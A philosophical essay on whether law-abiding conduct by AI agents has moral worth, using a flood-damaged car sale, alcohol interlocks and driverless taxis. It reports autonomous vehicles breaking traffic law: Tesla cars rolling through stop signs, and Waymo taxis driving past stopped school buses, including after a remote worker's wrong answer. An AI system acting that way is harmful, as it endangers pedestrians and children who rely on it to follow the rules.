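Suppose a used-car dealer's records show that one of its cars has been through a flood. The damage is invisible, and concealing it from a buyer is legally fraud. A saleswoman tells her customer about the flood, and an AI agent that handles the dealer's online enquiries tells its own customer. Neither buyer loses any money, whatever led the seller to speak. The disclosure is right, roughly, because keeping quiet would mean taking a person's money by deceiving him.

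The saleswoman might have disclosed the damage because she feared prosecution, because the firm had drilled her to read out the damage report and she did so without thinking, because concealment is illegal, or because she did not want the buyer to spend his savings on a ruined car. Each of these explanations has a counterpart for the AI agent. It might disclose the damage because it predicts that its developers would otherwise shut it down for fraud. Its training might simply have left it with a tendency to mention flood damage. It might check the plan to stay silent against the law and reject it as unlawful. Or it might be concerned for the buyer, if an AI agent can be concerned for anyone.

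| Seller and reason | Right reasons (Arpaly, Markovits) | Moral knowledge (Sliwa) |
|---|---|---|
| Saleswoman, fear of sanction | No credit | No credit |
| AI agent, avoiding a sanction | No credit | No credit |
| Saleswoman, training alone | No credit | No credit |
| AI agent, training alone | No credit | No credit |
| Saleswoman, "because it is illegal" | Little or none | Credit only if she knows that disclosure is right and cares about doing right |
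| AI agent, "because it is illegal" | Little or none, and only if it can act for reasons | Credit only if it can have such knowledge and such concern |
| Saleswoman, concern for the buyer | Full credit | Credit only if she also knows that disclosure is right and acts from a concern to do right |
| AI agent, concern for the buyer | Full credit if the concern is real | Credit only if it also has the knowledge and the concern to do right |

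Kant would disagree with Arpaly and Markovits about the last pair. If the saleswoman speaks up only because she feels sorry for the buyer, he would call her amiable but would not esteem her.

The fact that developers trained an AI system to behave well does not by itself show that its good conduct lacks moral worth. That conclusion also requires a claim about what the training produced. "Training alone" earns no credit when it leaves only a tendency to produce certain words in certain situations, but training might also make an agent responsive to the buyer's interests, in which case its conduct belongs in the last pair of rows. Human motives have a history too. The saleswoman's concern for strangers may go back to parents who rewarded her for sharing her toys, and we still give her credit for it. Huck acquired his view of Jim through experience, without deliberating, and Arpaly does not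 hold that against him.

### When the law is one of the reasons

A seller who discloses flood damage because concealment is illegal has a more respectable motive than one who fears prison, since she would disclose it even if nobody could catch her. Yet her act has little moral worth on the right-reasons view. Deceiving a buyer would be wrong even if no law forbade it, and the law adds little to the wrong. She is responding to the illegality that normally accompanies fraud, but not to the deception or the buyer's loss. Like the tenant with the bicycle, she would stop disclosing the damage if the legislature repealed the law.

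Her position is not as bad as Ron's. A person's ethnicity never affects how wrong it is to kill him, but the law sometimes does affect whether an act is right or wrong. Suppose a new rule requires dealers to keep customers' deposits in a separate bank account, so that customers can get their money back if the firm fails. Before the rule, a careful dealer might have protected the deposits equally well another way. Once customers and their banks rely on the separate accounts, the legal requirement is part of the reason it is right to use one. A dealer who uses one because the law requires it is responding to something that matters morally, though she would deserve more credit if she also cared about the rule's purpose.

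How often "because it is illegal" matches what makes an act right depends on the dispute about the empty road. Smith and Raz deny that a legal requirement generally gives people a moral reason of its own. If they are right, the match will be rare. If Valentini is right that we owe respect to the people who accept a norm as binding, illegality is often a moral reason, and an agent that responds to it deserves some credit. In the case of fraud, the credit would still be small, because disrespect for the norm is only a small part of what is wrong with cheating someone.

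Sliwa's account offers a better defence of obedience. A new saleswoman may not understand why an apparently harmless financing arrangement is wrong, but she may have good reason to trust her country's consumer law as a guide to how she ought to treat customers. If she learns from the law that the arrangement is wrong, and refuses to offer it because she wants to do right, her refusal can have moral worth. But she is then using the law as a source of moral information rather than obeying it merely because it is the law, and she would stop relying on it if she discovered that it was a bad source.

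An AI agent could follow the same route only if it used the law in this way, which may require moral judgement. Davis (2018), in *Law Without Mind*, accepts that computers may come to predict how courts will interpret the law as well as lawyers can, or better. But he argues that anyone who consults the law for moral guidance has to make moral judgements in interpreting it. Suppose the law forbids a dealer to "mislead" buyers, and the flood damage is disclosed on page forty of the contract. A system could predict that the firm would lose in court. If it disclosed the damage more prominently only for that reason, its motive would look much like the fear of sanction. To treat the rule as guidance about what the buyer is owed, it would have to judge what counts as misleading him. Designers may want AI agents to obey the law so that the agents need not make such judgements.

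### Moral agency without a mind

How the AI agent fares has so far depended on whether it can act for reasons, know what is right and care about anything. Some philosophers think a machine can be a moral agent without a mind, which might seem to settle the matter in its favour.

*Artificial intelligence as a moral agent* (Czyszczoń, 2025) describes the philosopher James Moor's four-level scale of machines. The lowest level includes any device whose operation affects people for good or ill, even a watch that helps its owner to be punctual. The second level is machines with safeguards built into their design, such as a cash machine that will not pay out more than the account balance. The third is systems that can identify conflicts between values and reason about them, and the fourth is full ethical agents with self-awareness, intentions and free will. Moor thought no existing machine had reached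 the fourth level. Czyszczoń notes that philosophers who follow Daniel Dennett think the right cognitive processes would be enough to reach it, while those who follow David Chalmers think full moral responsibility also requires conscious experience.

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders set a much lower threshold in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004). They count something as an agent if it interacts with its environment, can change its state without an external stimulus, and can change the rules that govern how its state changes. They consider such an agent a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or harm, even if it has no feelings, intentions or free will. They also suggest that people could respond to an artificial agent that does harm by modifying, disconnecting or deleting it.

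But Floridi and Sanders do not claim that such agents deserve credit. They distinguish accountability, which an agent has when it is the source of some good or harm, from responsibility, which praise and blame require. Their example is a search-and-rescue dog that finds people under the snow. Its handlers make a great fuss of it, but for the dog the search is a game, and it bears no moral responsibility for the rescue. If AI systems are moral agents only in the way that this dog is, their lawful conduct can have great value for those affected without having moral worth.

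Carissa Véliz argues in *Moral Zombies* (2021) that algorithms are not moral agents in any sense. In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary being that behaves exactly as a person does but has no experiences, and Véliz thinks algorithms are a kind of moral zombie. She argues that an agent must know from experience what pain is to understand what it means to hurt someone. An algorithm that feels nothing can have a list of values with numbers for their importance, but it cannot value anything, so it cannot act for moral reasons.

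Floridi and Sanders could accept most of what Véliz says about responsibility. They disagree with her mainly about whether "moral agent" is a good name for something that does good or harm but deserves neither praise nor blame. The choice of name matters in practice, since the computer scientist Joanna Bryson has warned, in arguments that Czyszczoń summarises, that treating machines as agents may let designers shift the blame onto them. But anyone who claims that an AI system's acts have moral worth would still need to answer Véliz's argument.

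Véliz's premise about pain is plausible for cruelty but less so for fraud. The buyer of the flood-damaged car loses his savings, and a seller can understand what is wrong with that without having felt a particular sensation. Véliz could reply that losing one's savings matters only because of how life then goes for the person who lost them, and that a being with no experience of life going badly has no idea what this means. This reply is stronger, but it rules out only systems that feel nothing and leaves open whether some future system might feel something.

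Not all theories of moral worth require the experience that Véliz demands. Kant insists that the command not to lie binds every rational being, not only humans, so a machine is not excluded just because it is not human. But he describes respect for the law as consciousness that one's will is subject to it, and it is doubtful that any present system has such consciousness, or a will. Arpaly's requirement is easier to separate from conscious thought, since Huck does not know why he helps Jim. She treats moral concern as a form of desire and deliberately avoids choosing a theory of desire. Instead she lists three rough signs of it: what a person feels, what they notice and how much it takes to stop them.

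An AI sales agent could show the last two signs. It might notice that the buyer has misunderstood the damage report and explain it again, even though letting the misunderstanding stand would earn the dealer more. The first sign is much more doubtful. The system may have some moral concern if desire consists in what an agent notices and pursues, but if desire requires feeling, it has none unless it is sentient. We can't tell which theory is correct from the system's sales record or from the law.

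### The soldier and the autonomous weapon

Philosophers have raised this problem most forcefully about weapons that choose their own targets. In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015), Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser grant for the sake of argument that such a weapon could make the same decisions as a good soldier, or better ones. But they think it would still fail to act for the right reasons, which many people believe those who kill in war should do. We would be troubled by a soldier who joined the army to kill members of a race he hated, even if he only shot at legitimate targets.

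Purves, Jenkins and Strawser argue that an autonomous weapon cannot act for the right reasons because it cannot act for reasons at all. On one common theory, people act for reasons when their beliefs and desires cause their actions in the appropriate way. On another, they do so when they take some fact to count in favour of what they do. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser think that a machine has no beliefs or desires and cannot take facts to count in favour of anything. They conclude that its decisions are morally deficient in at least one respect, even when a conscientious soldier would have made the same ones.

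One reply is that the reasons belong to people. Michael Robillard argues in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2018) that what looks like the weapon's decision comes from the people who designed and deployed it. If they built it to spare civilians because civilians have a right not to be attacked, there are right reasons behind what it does. This reply works best when the designers could foresee the decision. They did not have this street or this person in mind, and the less they could predict what the weapon would do there, the harder it is to say it acted on their reasons.

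One can also accept that the machine has no reasons and deny that this makes its decisions deficient. The racist soldier has a bad motive, whereas a machine, like a landslide, has no motives at all. Purves and Jenkins later developed a similar thought with Brian Talbot in *When Robots Should Do the Wrong Thing* (2017). They argued that robots are not agents, so the moral rules that forbid people to do certain things for the sake of a better outcome do not apply to them.

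The original argument is stronger for killing than for selling cars. Someone a weapon is about to kill might reasonably want the decision to rest with a being that understands what it is to take a life. The buyer of a flood-damaged car needs to hear about the flood, and he has little cause to complain if the seller who tells him doesn't know what it is like to lose money. So if an AI agent can't act for reasons, its lawful conduct would lack moral worth, but that would not wrong the people it deals with.

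### Moral performance and moral competence

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser wrote before large language models, which can produce moral reasoning that seems sensible. This makes it less obvious that a machine cannot take a fact to count in favour of an action. It also makes the question harder to test, because a model may have learned what people write when they reason about morality without that reasoning affecting what it does.

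In *A Roadmap for Evaluating Moral Competence in Large Language Models*, Julia Haas and colleagues (2026) distinguish moral performance, the ability to produce morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, the ability to produce them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. This closely resembles Arpaly's distinction. Haas and colleagues think that evaluators have concentrated too much on performance, and that competence is hard to measure partly because a model can imitate moral reasoning without the understanding it seems to show. They call this the facsimile problem. The AI sales agent performs well if it tells the buyer about the flood, but it is competent only if it does so because of the buyer's interests or something else that matters morally.

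Some researchers have begun to grade a model's reasoning as well as its answer. *MoReBench* (2025), by Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues, contains 1,000 moral scenarios, each with criteria that experts thought good reasoning about the case should meet. This improves on counting correct verdicts, because a model can reach the right verdict for a silly reason, as Ron does. But a written justification doesn't prove that the reasons in it guided the model's answer, just as the shopkeeper could write a fine essay on honesty that had no influence on his prices.

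Evidence about what produces a model's conduct would be more informative. Suppose researchers found a representation inside the sales agent of what the buyer stands to lose, and the agent stopped disclosing flood damage when they suppressed it. Suppose too that the agent kept disclosing the damage when the law did not require it and when the dealer's instructions discouraged it. It would then be hard to argue that the agent was merely obeying. Véliz could still say that the buyer's loss was only an item on the agent's list of values, but someone who thinks concern consists in what an agent notices and acts on would have much less reason to deny the machine the credit Arpaly gives Huck.

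## A car that will not start for a drunk driver: compliance with no choice to disobey

An alcohol interlock is a breath tester wired to a car's ignition. Before each trip the driver blows into a tube, and a sensor measures the alcohol in his breath. The engine will start only if the reading is within a preset limit. Otherwise the driver has to wait or go home some other way. Most devices also require further samples during the trip, because a sober friend could blow into the tube to start the car for a drunk driver.

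A man whose ignition interlock stops him from driving drunk conforms to the law, but only because the car won't start. He would have conformed even if he had despised the law or never heard of it. His case shows what value compliance still has when a person could not have disobeyed.

### The American plan for every new car

In the United States, courts order convicted drunk drivers to use interlocks. In November 2021 Congress went further and, in Section 24220 of the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act, told the government to require all new passenger cars to have technology that detects drunk or impaired drivers and can "prevent or limit" the car's operation. The technology has to be passive, so the driver would not blow into anything. Sensors might measure alcohol in the air around him or through the skin of his finger, or the car might detect impairment from his steering and camera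 images of his eyes.

The rule was due in November 2024, with a possible extension of up to three years. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the responsible regulator, explained the delay to Congress in February 2026. According to NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), no car in production can passively measure whether a driver has reached the legal limit of 0.08 grams of alcohol per decilitre of blood, and the error rate of existing technology near that limit is unacceptably high. Americans make about 227 billion driving trips a year. NHTSA estimated that even 99.9 per cent accuracy could mean millions or tens of millions of errors annually, counting both sober drivers stopped and drunk drivers let through. (One error in every thousand trips would actually come to 227 million.)

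The report gave no date for a rule. The mandate has survived politically so far. The Independent's *Federal law would stop the cars of drunk or impaired drivers* (2026) reported that the House of Representatives voted 268 to 164 in January against removing the mandate's funding. In June, however, a House committee approved an amendment to delay the mandate, according to La Nación's *Oficial y confirmado* (2026). In October, Blaze Media's *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* (2026), a column hostile to the mandate, noted that NHTSA had still not formally proposed anything.

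### Law and architecture

In *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999), the American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig contrasted law with architecture, meaning the physical or digital design of the things and places people use. Law relies on the threat of a penalty after people act, whereas architecture limits what they can do in the first place. A driver can ignore a speed limit and risk the fine, but a speed bump jolts his car whether or not he knows about the limit.

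Michael Rich (2013), in *Should We Make Crime Impossible?*, applied this contrast to criminal law. A traffic camera may catch everyone who runs a red light, but it still works by deterrence. A device that brakes the car automatically isn't meant to influence the driver's decision at all. Rich writes that under ordinary crime control people are told they "shouldn't" commit a crime, while under what he calls an impossibility structure they "can't".

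Rich defines an impossibility structure as one that applies to everyone, so a court-ordered interlock for one convicted driver is not an example. The difference matters for Fuller's view of a responsible agent as someone who must answer for his failures. The convicted driver broke a published rule, and a court called him to account. The court's order is also a rule, and he could break it by borrowing his brother's car. By contrast, the system planned for all new cars would be installed regardless of anything the driver has done.

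### The argument from agency at the car door

Suppose the planned system works. A man leaves a bar well over the limit, gets into his car and presses the start button. The car doesn't move, so he swears and calls a taxi.

The argument from contribution clearly applies to the driver, because everyone else on the road is as safe as if he had chosen not to drive. But the argument from agency does not apply, because he did not govern his own conduct by any rule that evening. The lock stopped him from driving regardless of his reasons, without giving him a reason to refrain.

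A rule is still addressed to him, because drunk driving remains a crime. Rich argues that it would have to remain one even if every car had a lock, since some people will get round the lock. A woman in the same bar had left her car at home because she knew that she would be drinking and that drunk driving is illegal. She still used the abilities that legality respects, even though her car would not have started for her either.

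Her case suggests that an agent can deserve credit without having had a choice to disobey. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in 1969 that someone can be responsible for what she does even if she could not have done otherwise, as long as whatever removed the alternatives played no part in her doing it. The lock played no part in the woman's decision, but it fully explains why the man did not drive. So the argument from agency should be only that compliance lacks such worth when it happens because of the lock, not that a lock on the car destroys the worth of everybody's compliance.

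Fuller's principles also still bind the government that requires the lock. Rich describes a detector accurate to within 0.0003 grams per decilitre. To be sure of stopping everyone at the legal limit of 0.08, its makers can set it to stop anyone who measures 0.0797 or more, but then it will sometimes stop people who are within the law. This fails Fuller's principle of congruence, because the car would be enforcing a slightly different rule from the one Congress announced. A driver could object to that even if she has no complaint about being unable to drive drunk.

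### What people lose when they cannot do wrong

The British legal scholar Roger Brownsword calls this way of governing "technological management". Deryck Beyleveld and Brownsword (2019), in *Punitive and preventive justice in an era of profiling, smart prediction*, define it as using technology to control which options people have in practice, where a government might have used rules instead. They observe that it gives people neither moral nor prudential reasons to comply. They take up a thought experiment by the philosopher Shannon Vallor, who imagines an Athens whose citizens hardly notice the laws at work. The citizens almost never do wrong, but they can't explain why they act well or what makes their conduct good. Beyleveld and Brownsword conclude that we cannot treat such people as moral beings.

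They also ask how locks would affect different people. Someone who already complies for moral reasons loses the chance to show it, and may gradually stop thinking of compliance as a moral matter. The second loss is more serious. The woman who left her car at home is no worse a person if nobody can tell her apart from the man with the taxi. But if drivers come to rely on the car to detect when they have had too much, fewer people will decide to leave it at home, as she did.

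The Canadian legal scholar Ian Kerr thought this could happen across the whole of life. In *Digital Locks and the Automation of Virtue* (2010) he argued that if locks became widespread, people would lose both the ability and the desire to develop practical wisdom, the trained judgement that the virtues require. AcaWiki's summary mentions his example of a golf cart that cuts out when someone drives it towards the green. A golfer with an ordinary cart learns to keep off the grass out of consideration for others, and also learns to drive straight across it if another player has collapsed there. Kerr's cart gives him no occasion to learn either.

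This objection is stronger against a world full of locks than against a single lock. A driver who cannot drive drunk can still speed, park across a neighbour's drive or leave the scene of an accident, so she still has many opportunities for moral education.

Locks can also stop people from disobeying laws they ought to disobey. Beyleveld and Brownsword quote the writer Evgeny Morozov on Rosa Parks, who in 1955 refused to give up her seat on a segregated bus in Alabama. Morozov points out that she could refuse only because the system was inefficient. If sensors and facial recognition had allocated the seats, she would never have been sitting where the driver could ask her to move. Rich adds that American courts struck down several unjust criminal laws only after someone had broken them and appealed the conviction, as Mildred and Richard Loving did with Virginia's ban on interracial marriage.

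### Deaths against occasions for virtue

NHTSA counted 12,429 deaths in 2023 in American crashes involving a driver at or above the legal alcohol limit. If a reliable lock could prevent even a fraction of these deaths, it is hard to object that the lock deprives drunk people of a chance to choose well, because giving them that chance endangers other road users who never agreed to the risk.

Rich's analysis mostly favours the lock. A ban on drunk driving is not paternalistic, because it exists mainly to protect other people, and the American constitution does not directly protect driving. He sees more room for dispute about drivers who are barely over the limit. Of the nearly 10,000 deaths in 2010 that involved a driver with a blood alcohol level over 0.08, more than 6,000 involved one above 0.15. He is much warier of perfect prevention elsewhere. In *The Perfect Non-Crime* (2012) he wrote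 that for most offences the threat to individual freedom is too great, because perfect prevention threatens people's freedom of thought, not because they have a right to commit crimes.

Beyleveld and Brownsword don't reject technological management either, but they think it should probably be a last resort wherever people can reasonably doubt that a measure is right. That seems a sensible line, and hardly anyone drives drunk as a matter of conscience. Emergencies are a more serious difficulty. A father who has had three glasses of wine may be the only person who can get his child to hospital, but other drivers could abuse any exception made for him.

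This defence rests entirely on the lock's value to those affected. On this view, the stopped driver deserves no credit, but saving lives matters more.

### Three ways to build an obedient agent

An AI agent that always obeys the law could resemble either the stopped man or the woman who left her car at home, depending on how its developers made it obey. Suppose a car-hire firm uses an AI agent to take bookings, and the law forbids the firm from hiring out cars to anyone without a valid licence.

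The firm could block the action by having its booking software release the key code only if the customer's licence number appeared in the national register. The agent could try to hire a car to an unlicensed customer but would fail, like the man outside the bar. The failed attempts would reveal little about the agent, because it might simply be submitting every application and leaving the software to reject the unlawful ones. Rich makes the same point about people. On Rich's account, someone who knows that a structure will stop any real offence can stop worrying about what the law forbids, and from outside looks just like someone who wants to break it.

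The developer could instead train the agent until it always turned unlicensed customers away. An interlock leaves the drunk man wanting to drive, but training changes what the agent tends to do. The closest comparison in Rich's article is with drugs that dampen antisocial desires, which he imagines a government putting in the water supply. This comparison is slightly unfair to training, because the drugs suppress desires that people already have, whereas the agent may have no aims until it is trained.

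Or the developer could build an agent that reads the law and checks its plans against it. A visitor has a foreign licence that is not in the national register. The agent finds a section that recognises foreign licences for a visitor's first twelve months, asks him when he entered the country and completes the booking. The blocking software would have refused him. An agent with only a trained disposition might have accepted or refused him, depending on the examples in its training.

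These designs can overlap, since training also produces the agent that reads statutes, and a careful firm might add a block as well. But they respond differently to a change in the law. Suppose the legislature publishes an amendment allowing firms to hire out cars to learner drivers who bring a qualified driver. The block won't change until an engineer rewrites the software, and the trained disposition won't change until the developer retrains the agent. Only the agent that reads the law can change its conduct in direct response to the amendment.

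This is why a lawgiver can address only the reading agent in anything like Fuller's sense. With the other designs, the lawgiver addresses the firm and the developer, who then build the rule into a machine. King Rex could have had a secret rule built into the booking software, and it would have worked. An agent that has to read the law could not follow a secret rule, and contradictory or unintelligible rules would give it the same trouble they give a human subject. Any proposal to require law-following design therefore has to specify how the system comes to follow the law, as well as the conduct it wants.

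Even the reading agent meets only part of Fuller's description, because the firm or the developer will have to answer for its mistakes. Its training may also make its obedience as fixed as the interlock's effect, by ensuring that it drops every plan it finds unlawful. That alone need not count against it. Someone who says she could never drive drunk, because she can't stop imagining the child she might hit, is no less admirable for that inability. But her inability comes from understanding what the law protects. If the agent drops unlawful plans only because the statute forbids them, it merely obeys, and the argument from agency still gives no reason to credit it.

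### Whether designing an agent to obey wrongs anyone

Restricting a person requires a justification because it interferes with plans she already has. When a developer builds an agent to obey the law, there is usually no earlier agent whose plans the design interferes with, and nobody can wrong an AI system that has no interests.

This reply would not be enough if the system had interests. If scientists engineered a human child who could not break any statute, most people would be appalled, even though no freer version of her had ever existed. They would object that she could judge for herself but never act on her judgement when it conflicted with the law. The same objection would apply to an AI system with comparable abilities and a stake in using them. A block on illegal actions might frustrate such a system constantly. Training might spare it that frustration by shaping its aims, but we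 would consider shaping a human adult's aims in this way a worse intrusion than a block. An agent that could understand the law's purposes and object openly to a rule would have more of what the child lacks, even if it never broke the rule.

The people who use these agents have interests, whatever we decide about the machines. A customer has no right to hire a car illegally, so the firm does not wrong an unlicensed driver by refusing him. It may wrong the visitor with the valid foreign licence if its software turns him away and nobody will hear his complaint. Rich suggests that alcohol detectors should keep records so that drivers stopped by mistake can seek a remedy afterwards, and the firm could keep similar records for its customers.

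Users may also lose some of their ability to protest. A woman whose AI agent refuses to help her break an unjust law can still break it herself if she can act without the agent. If AI agents drove the buses and assigned the seats, she might have no chance to disobey an unjust seating law.

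## Driverless taxis and traffic law: what people gain from predictable conduct

Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American cities, and everyone else on the street has to judge what the taxis will do next. Traffic law makes this easier if the taxis follow it. A child who gets off a school bus can cross the road safely as long as the cars wait. It makes no difference to her whether a car waits because its driver is kind, because its driver fears a fine, or because its software is programmed to stop.

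A machine's lawful conduct is more useful to other people on the road than almost anywhere else, and regulators have kept detailed records of how self-driving cars break the law.

### Tesla's rolling stops

In October 2020 Tesla gave some customers a test version of Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system that a human has to supervise. It included a feature called "rolling stop". According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which Tesla submitted, the feature let a car pass through an all-way stop, a junction with a stop sign on every approach, at up to 5.6 miles per hour.

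The owner first had to enable the feature. The car then rolled through only if it was already below that speed, visibility was sufficient, every road into the junction had a limit of 30 miles per hour or less, and the sensors detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. Otherwise it stopped completely.

Many human drivers probably roll through stop signs less carefully than Tesla's cars did. Tesla told NHTSA that it knew of no collisions, injuries or deaths connected with the rolling-stop feature. But after two meetings with the regulator in January 2022, it agreed to recall 53,822 cars by sending them an update that disabled the feature. A year later, Fortune (2023) reported that Tesla was recalling all 362,758 cars with the test software, and that one of the faults was again a failure to stop completely.

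Even if the sensors never missed anybody, Tesla's rolling-stop feature made its cars harder for other people to predict. Someone walking towards the junction could not tell whether the owner of an approaching Tesla had enabled rolling stops, or whether the car had detected her. If every car always stopped, she would not need to know either.

### Waymo and the school buses

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus showing its stop signals and to stay stopped. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis began driving on too early after stopping for school buses.

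Waymo explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). It had designed its cars to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. A software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' movements. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and moved off to let it through while the stop arm was still out, breaking the rule that protects the bus's passengers.

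Waymo traced the first such pass of a stopped school bus to 22 September and knew of 12 police citations between then and mid-November. NHTSA opened an inquiry on 17 October because of media reports, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Waymo installed corrected software in all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November and filed a formal recall in December. It told NHTSA that no collisions had occurred. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the company believed its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses.

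The school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 incidents and wanted Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children travelled to and from school. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025) asked the company on NHTSA's behalf whether it would do so. Waymo declined to suspend its service.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the federal accident investigators, reports that on the morning of 12 January 2026, after the correction, an empty Waymo taxi in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up pupils. Three other vehicles passed the bus before the taxi sent a remote worker in Michigan a message asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. A fourth vehicle passed before the worker answered "No". The taxi then drove past the bus, whose stop arms were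 still extended, and the vehicle behind did the same, without a crash.

The taxi had acted correctly until a person gave it the wrong answer, so even perfect driving software would not guarantee compliance if the company's staff can overrule it. Waymo's comparison with human drivers is also limited, because a taxi could easily drive better than the five other vehicles on that street and still be dangerous to children.

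The federal inquiry has since widened. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reported that on 9 November 2026 NHTSA announced a new query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles, to find out whether the correction had worked. Most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the correction. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. The lack of citations is encouraging, although police don't see every violation and schools were closed for part of that time.

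### Whom the police notify

An officer who sees an empty car run a red light has no driver to ticket. Since 1 July 2026, police in California have been able to send the manufacturer a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" instead. The manufacturer must respond within 72 hours, according to the law firm Covington's summary of the rules, *California's new AV rules open door to heavy-duty deployment* (2026). The state's Department of Motor Vehicles then investigates. If the manufacturer cannot correct the problem, the department can restrict, suspend or revoke its permit, The Washington Times (2026) reported.

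The California DMV can limit a fleet's size and speed, and where and in what weather it operates. In an emergency, local officials can electronically declare an area closed, and the manufacturer then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave, according to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

In all these cases the authorities address the company, and the company changes what the cars do. This is quite a good way to protect other road users, because a notice to the company can lead it to change every car in the fleet, whereas a ticket may make one human driver more careful.

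Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government can authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can travel "safely and legally". A vehicle meets the legal part of the test if its risk of committing a traffic infraction is acceptably low, but the Act doesn't specify how low that is. For safety, ministers must publish principles that aim for at least the standard of careful and competent human drivers. The traffic in Austin suggests that this is a better comparison than the average driver.

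### Illustration: when it pays to cross

One way to approach that question is to ask how reliable a car must be before a pedestrian can rely on it. The numbers in this illustration are invented.

A woman is waiting to cross the road as a driverless taxi approaches. She has priority, so the law requires the taxi to yield. Crossing now, instead of waiting for the taxi to pass, is worth *b* to her. If she crosses and the taxi fails to yield, she loses *L*. If *p* is the chance that it yields, the average value of crossing is:

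*b* − (1 − *p*)*L*

Waiting has a value of zero, so crossing is better only if *p* is greater than 1 − *b*/*L*. If *b* is 5 and *L* is 10,000, the threshold is 99.95 per cent, or one failure in 2,000.

| Chance that the taxi yields | Average value of crossing | What she does | What she gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 5 − 100 = −95 | Waits | 0 |
| 99.9% | 5 − 10 = −5 | Waits | 0 |
| 99.99% | 5 − 1 = 4 | Crosses | 4 |
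| 100% | 5 − 0 = 5 | Crosses | 5 |

The pedestrian can't plan around a taxi that yields 99 per cent of the time, even though that sounds fairly law-abiding. If the company cuts failures to one in 1,000, she still waits and gains nothing. At one in 10,000 she can cross, and perfection would add very little. If she valued her safety more highly, she would need a more reliable taxi. With *L* at 1,000,000, it would have to fail less than once in 200,000 times.

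This counts only what she gains by being able to plan. A small boy who runs into the road without thinking benefits from every improvement, because each one makes a taxi less likely to hit him.

The woman also has to know how reliable the taxi is. Suppose that half the cars on her street yield 99 per cent of the time and the other half 99.99 per cent, and that she can't tell them apart. The average is about 99.5 per cent, so she waits for all of them. About 96 per cent of the cars would have to be the more reliable kind before crossing was worth the risk. But if she can recognise the reliable ones, perhaps by the sensors on their roofs, she can cross in front of those straight away, however badly the others drive.

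Because the taxis in a fleet share software, people who have good evidence about one taxi know a lot about the others, whereas they learn little about one human driver from the courtesy of another. For the same reason, a single video of a taxi failing to yield may be enough to make people distrust them all.

Besides relying on a car's record, real pedestrians watch whether it slows down, and they may catch the driver's eye. A driverless taxi has no driver, so its slowing matters more. This makes the school bus fault particularly bad, because the taxis slowed or stopped and then drove on. People would take the slowing or stopping as a sign that it was safe to cross.

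### Testing the argument from contribution

In this calculation, a taxi that yields 99.99 per cent of the time is worth 4 to the woman whether it cares about her, obeys the statute for its own sake or has no motives.

The illustration supports the premise of the argument from contribution that planning depends on compliance, but it also shows how much compliance planning can require. If most cars on the street are unreliable and the woman can't tell which ones are reliable, one more reliable car doesn't help her plan.

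But suppose the council installs a barrier that comes down across the road when she presses a button and fails once in 10,000 times. She gains 4 from the barrier too. If the taxi's conduct had moral worth because it contributed to her plans, the barrier's operation would too, and nobody believes that. The taxi's compliance, like the barrier, is valuable as a means.

A defender of the argument could object, with some force, that the taxi is more closely connected with legality than the barrier is, because the taxi follows the law while the barrier only makes the road predictable. Suppose a company's taxis always yield to anyone standing at the kerb, even where cars have priority, but the company has never told anyone. Residents who have noticed this practice can rely on it when they plan, but a visitor can't, and she may not find out if the company drops it in the next update.

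A visitor can look up a published rule before she travels, and people who have never met can form the same expectations about cars they have never seen. If the legislature changes the rule from 1 March, pedestrians and taxis can both change what they do on that date. So a taxi that follows the published rule is more useful than one that follows a private habit just as regularly. Its obedience also helps make Fuller's principle of promulgation worthwhile, since publishing the rules of the road would do pedestrians little good if the cars ignored them.

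For a machine such as the taxi, the argument from contribution can probably establish at most that its compliance helps deliver the benefits of good lawmaking to the people the lawgiver meant to have them. But the pedestrians are still the ones who benefit, and a barrier that the council had to install and operate under a published rule would help them in the same way.

### When lawful driving is hard to predict

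People also use local habits to predict what other drivers will do. If most drivers in a district roll through stop signs, a driver may expect the car in front to do the same, and run into it when it stops. In many of the crashes reported during the early years of testing in California, a human driver hit a self-driving car from behind. These crashes are only weak evidence that lawful driving causes collisions, because human drivers often hit one another from behind too, and the damage alone isn't enough to tell what the driver behind expected.

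People on the road rely on different expectations, which is a problem for anyone who defends Tesla's rolling stops as a way of fitting in with human traffic. The driver behind may go by local habit, but a visitor on foot is more likely to go by the rule, and so is a child whose teacher has taught her that cars stop for the school bus. On that January morning in Austin, a taxi that copied the traffic around it would have passed the bus without stopping at all.

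When a pedestrian expects the taxi to stop and the driver behind expects it to keep going, it seems better to stop. The pedestrian stands to lose far more, and the driver can protect himself by keeping his distance. The taxi can also brake early and gently, so that a lawful stop surprises him less.

Keeping to specific rules is not always enough to protect people. In January 2026 a Waymo taxi struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, and the company reported minor injuries. NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the taxi had used appropriate caution, given that children were arriving at school. The inquiry also covers the speed limit, but a car can stay within it and still be going too fast for a street full of children.

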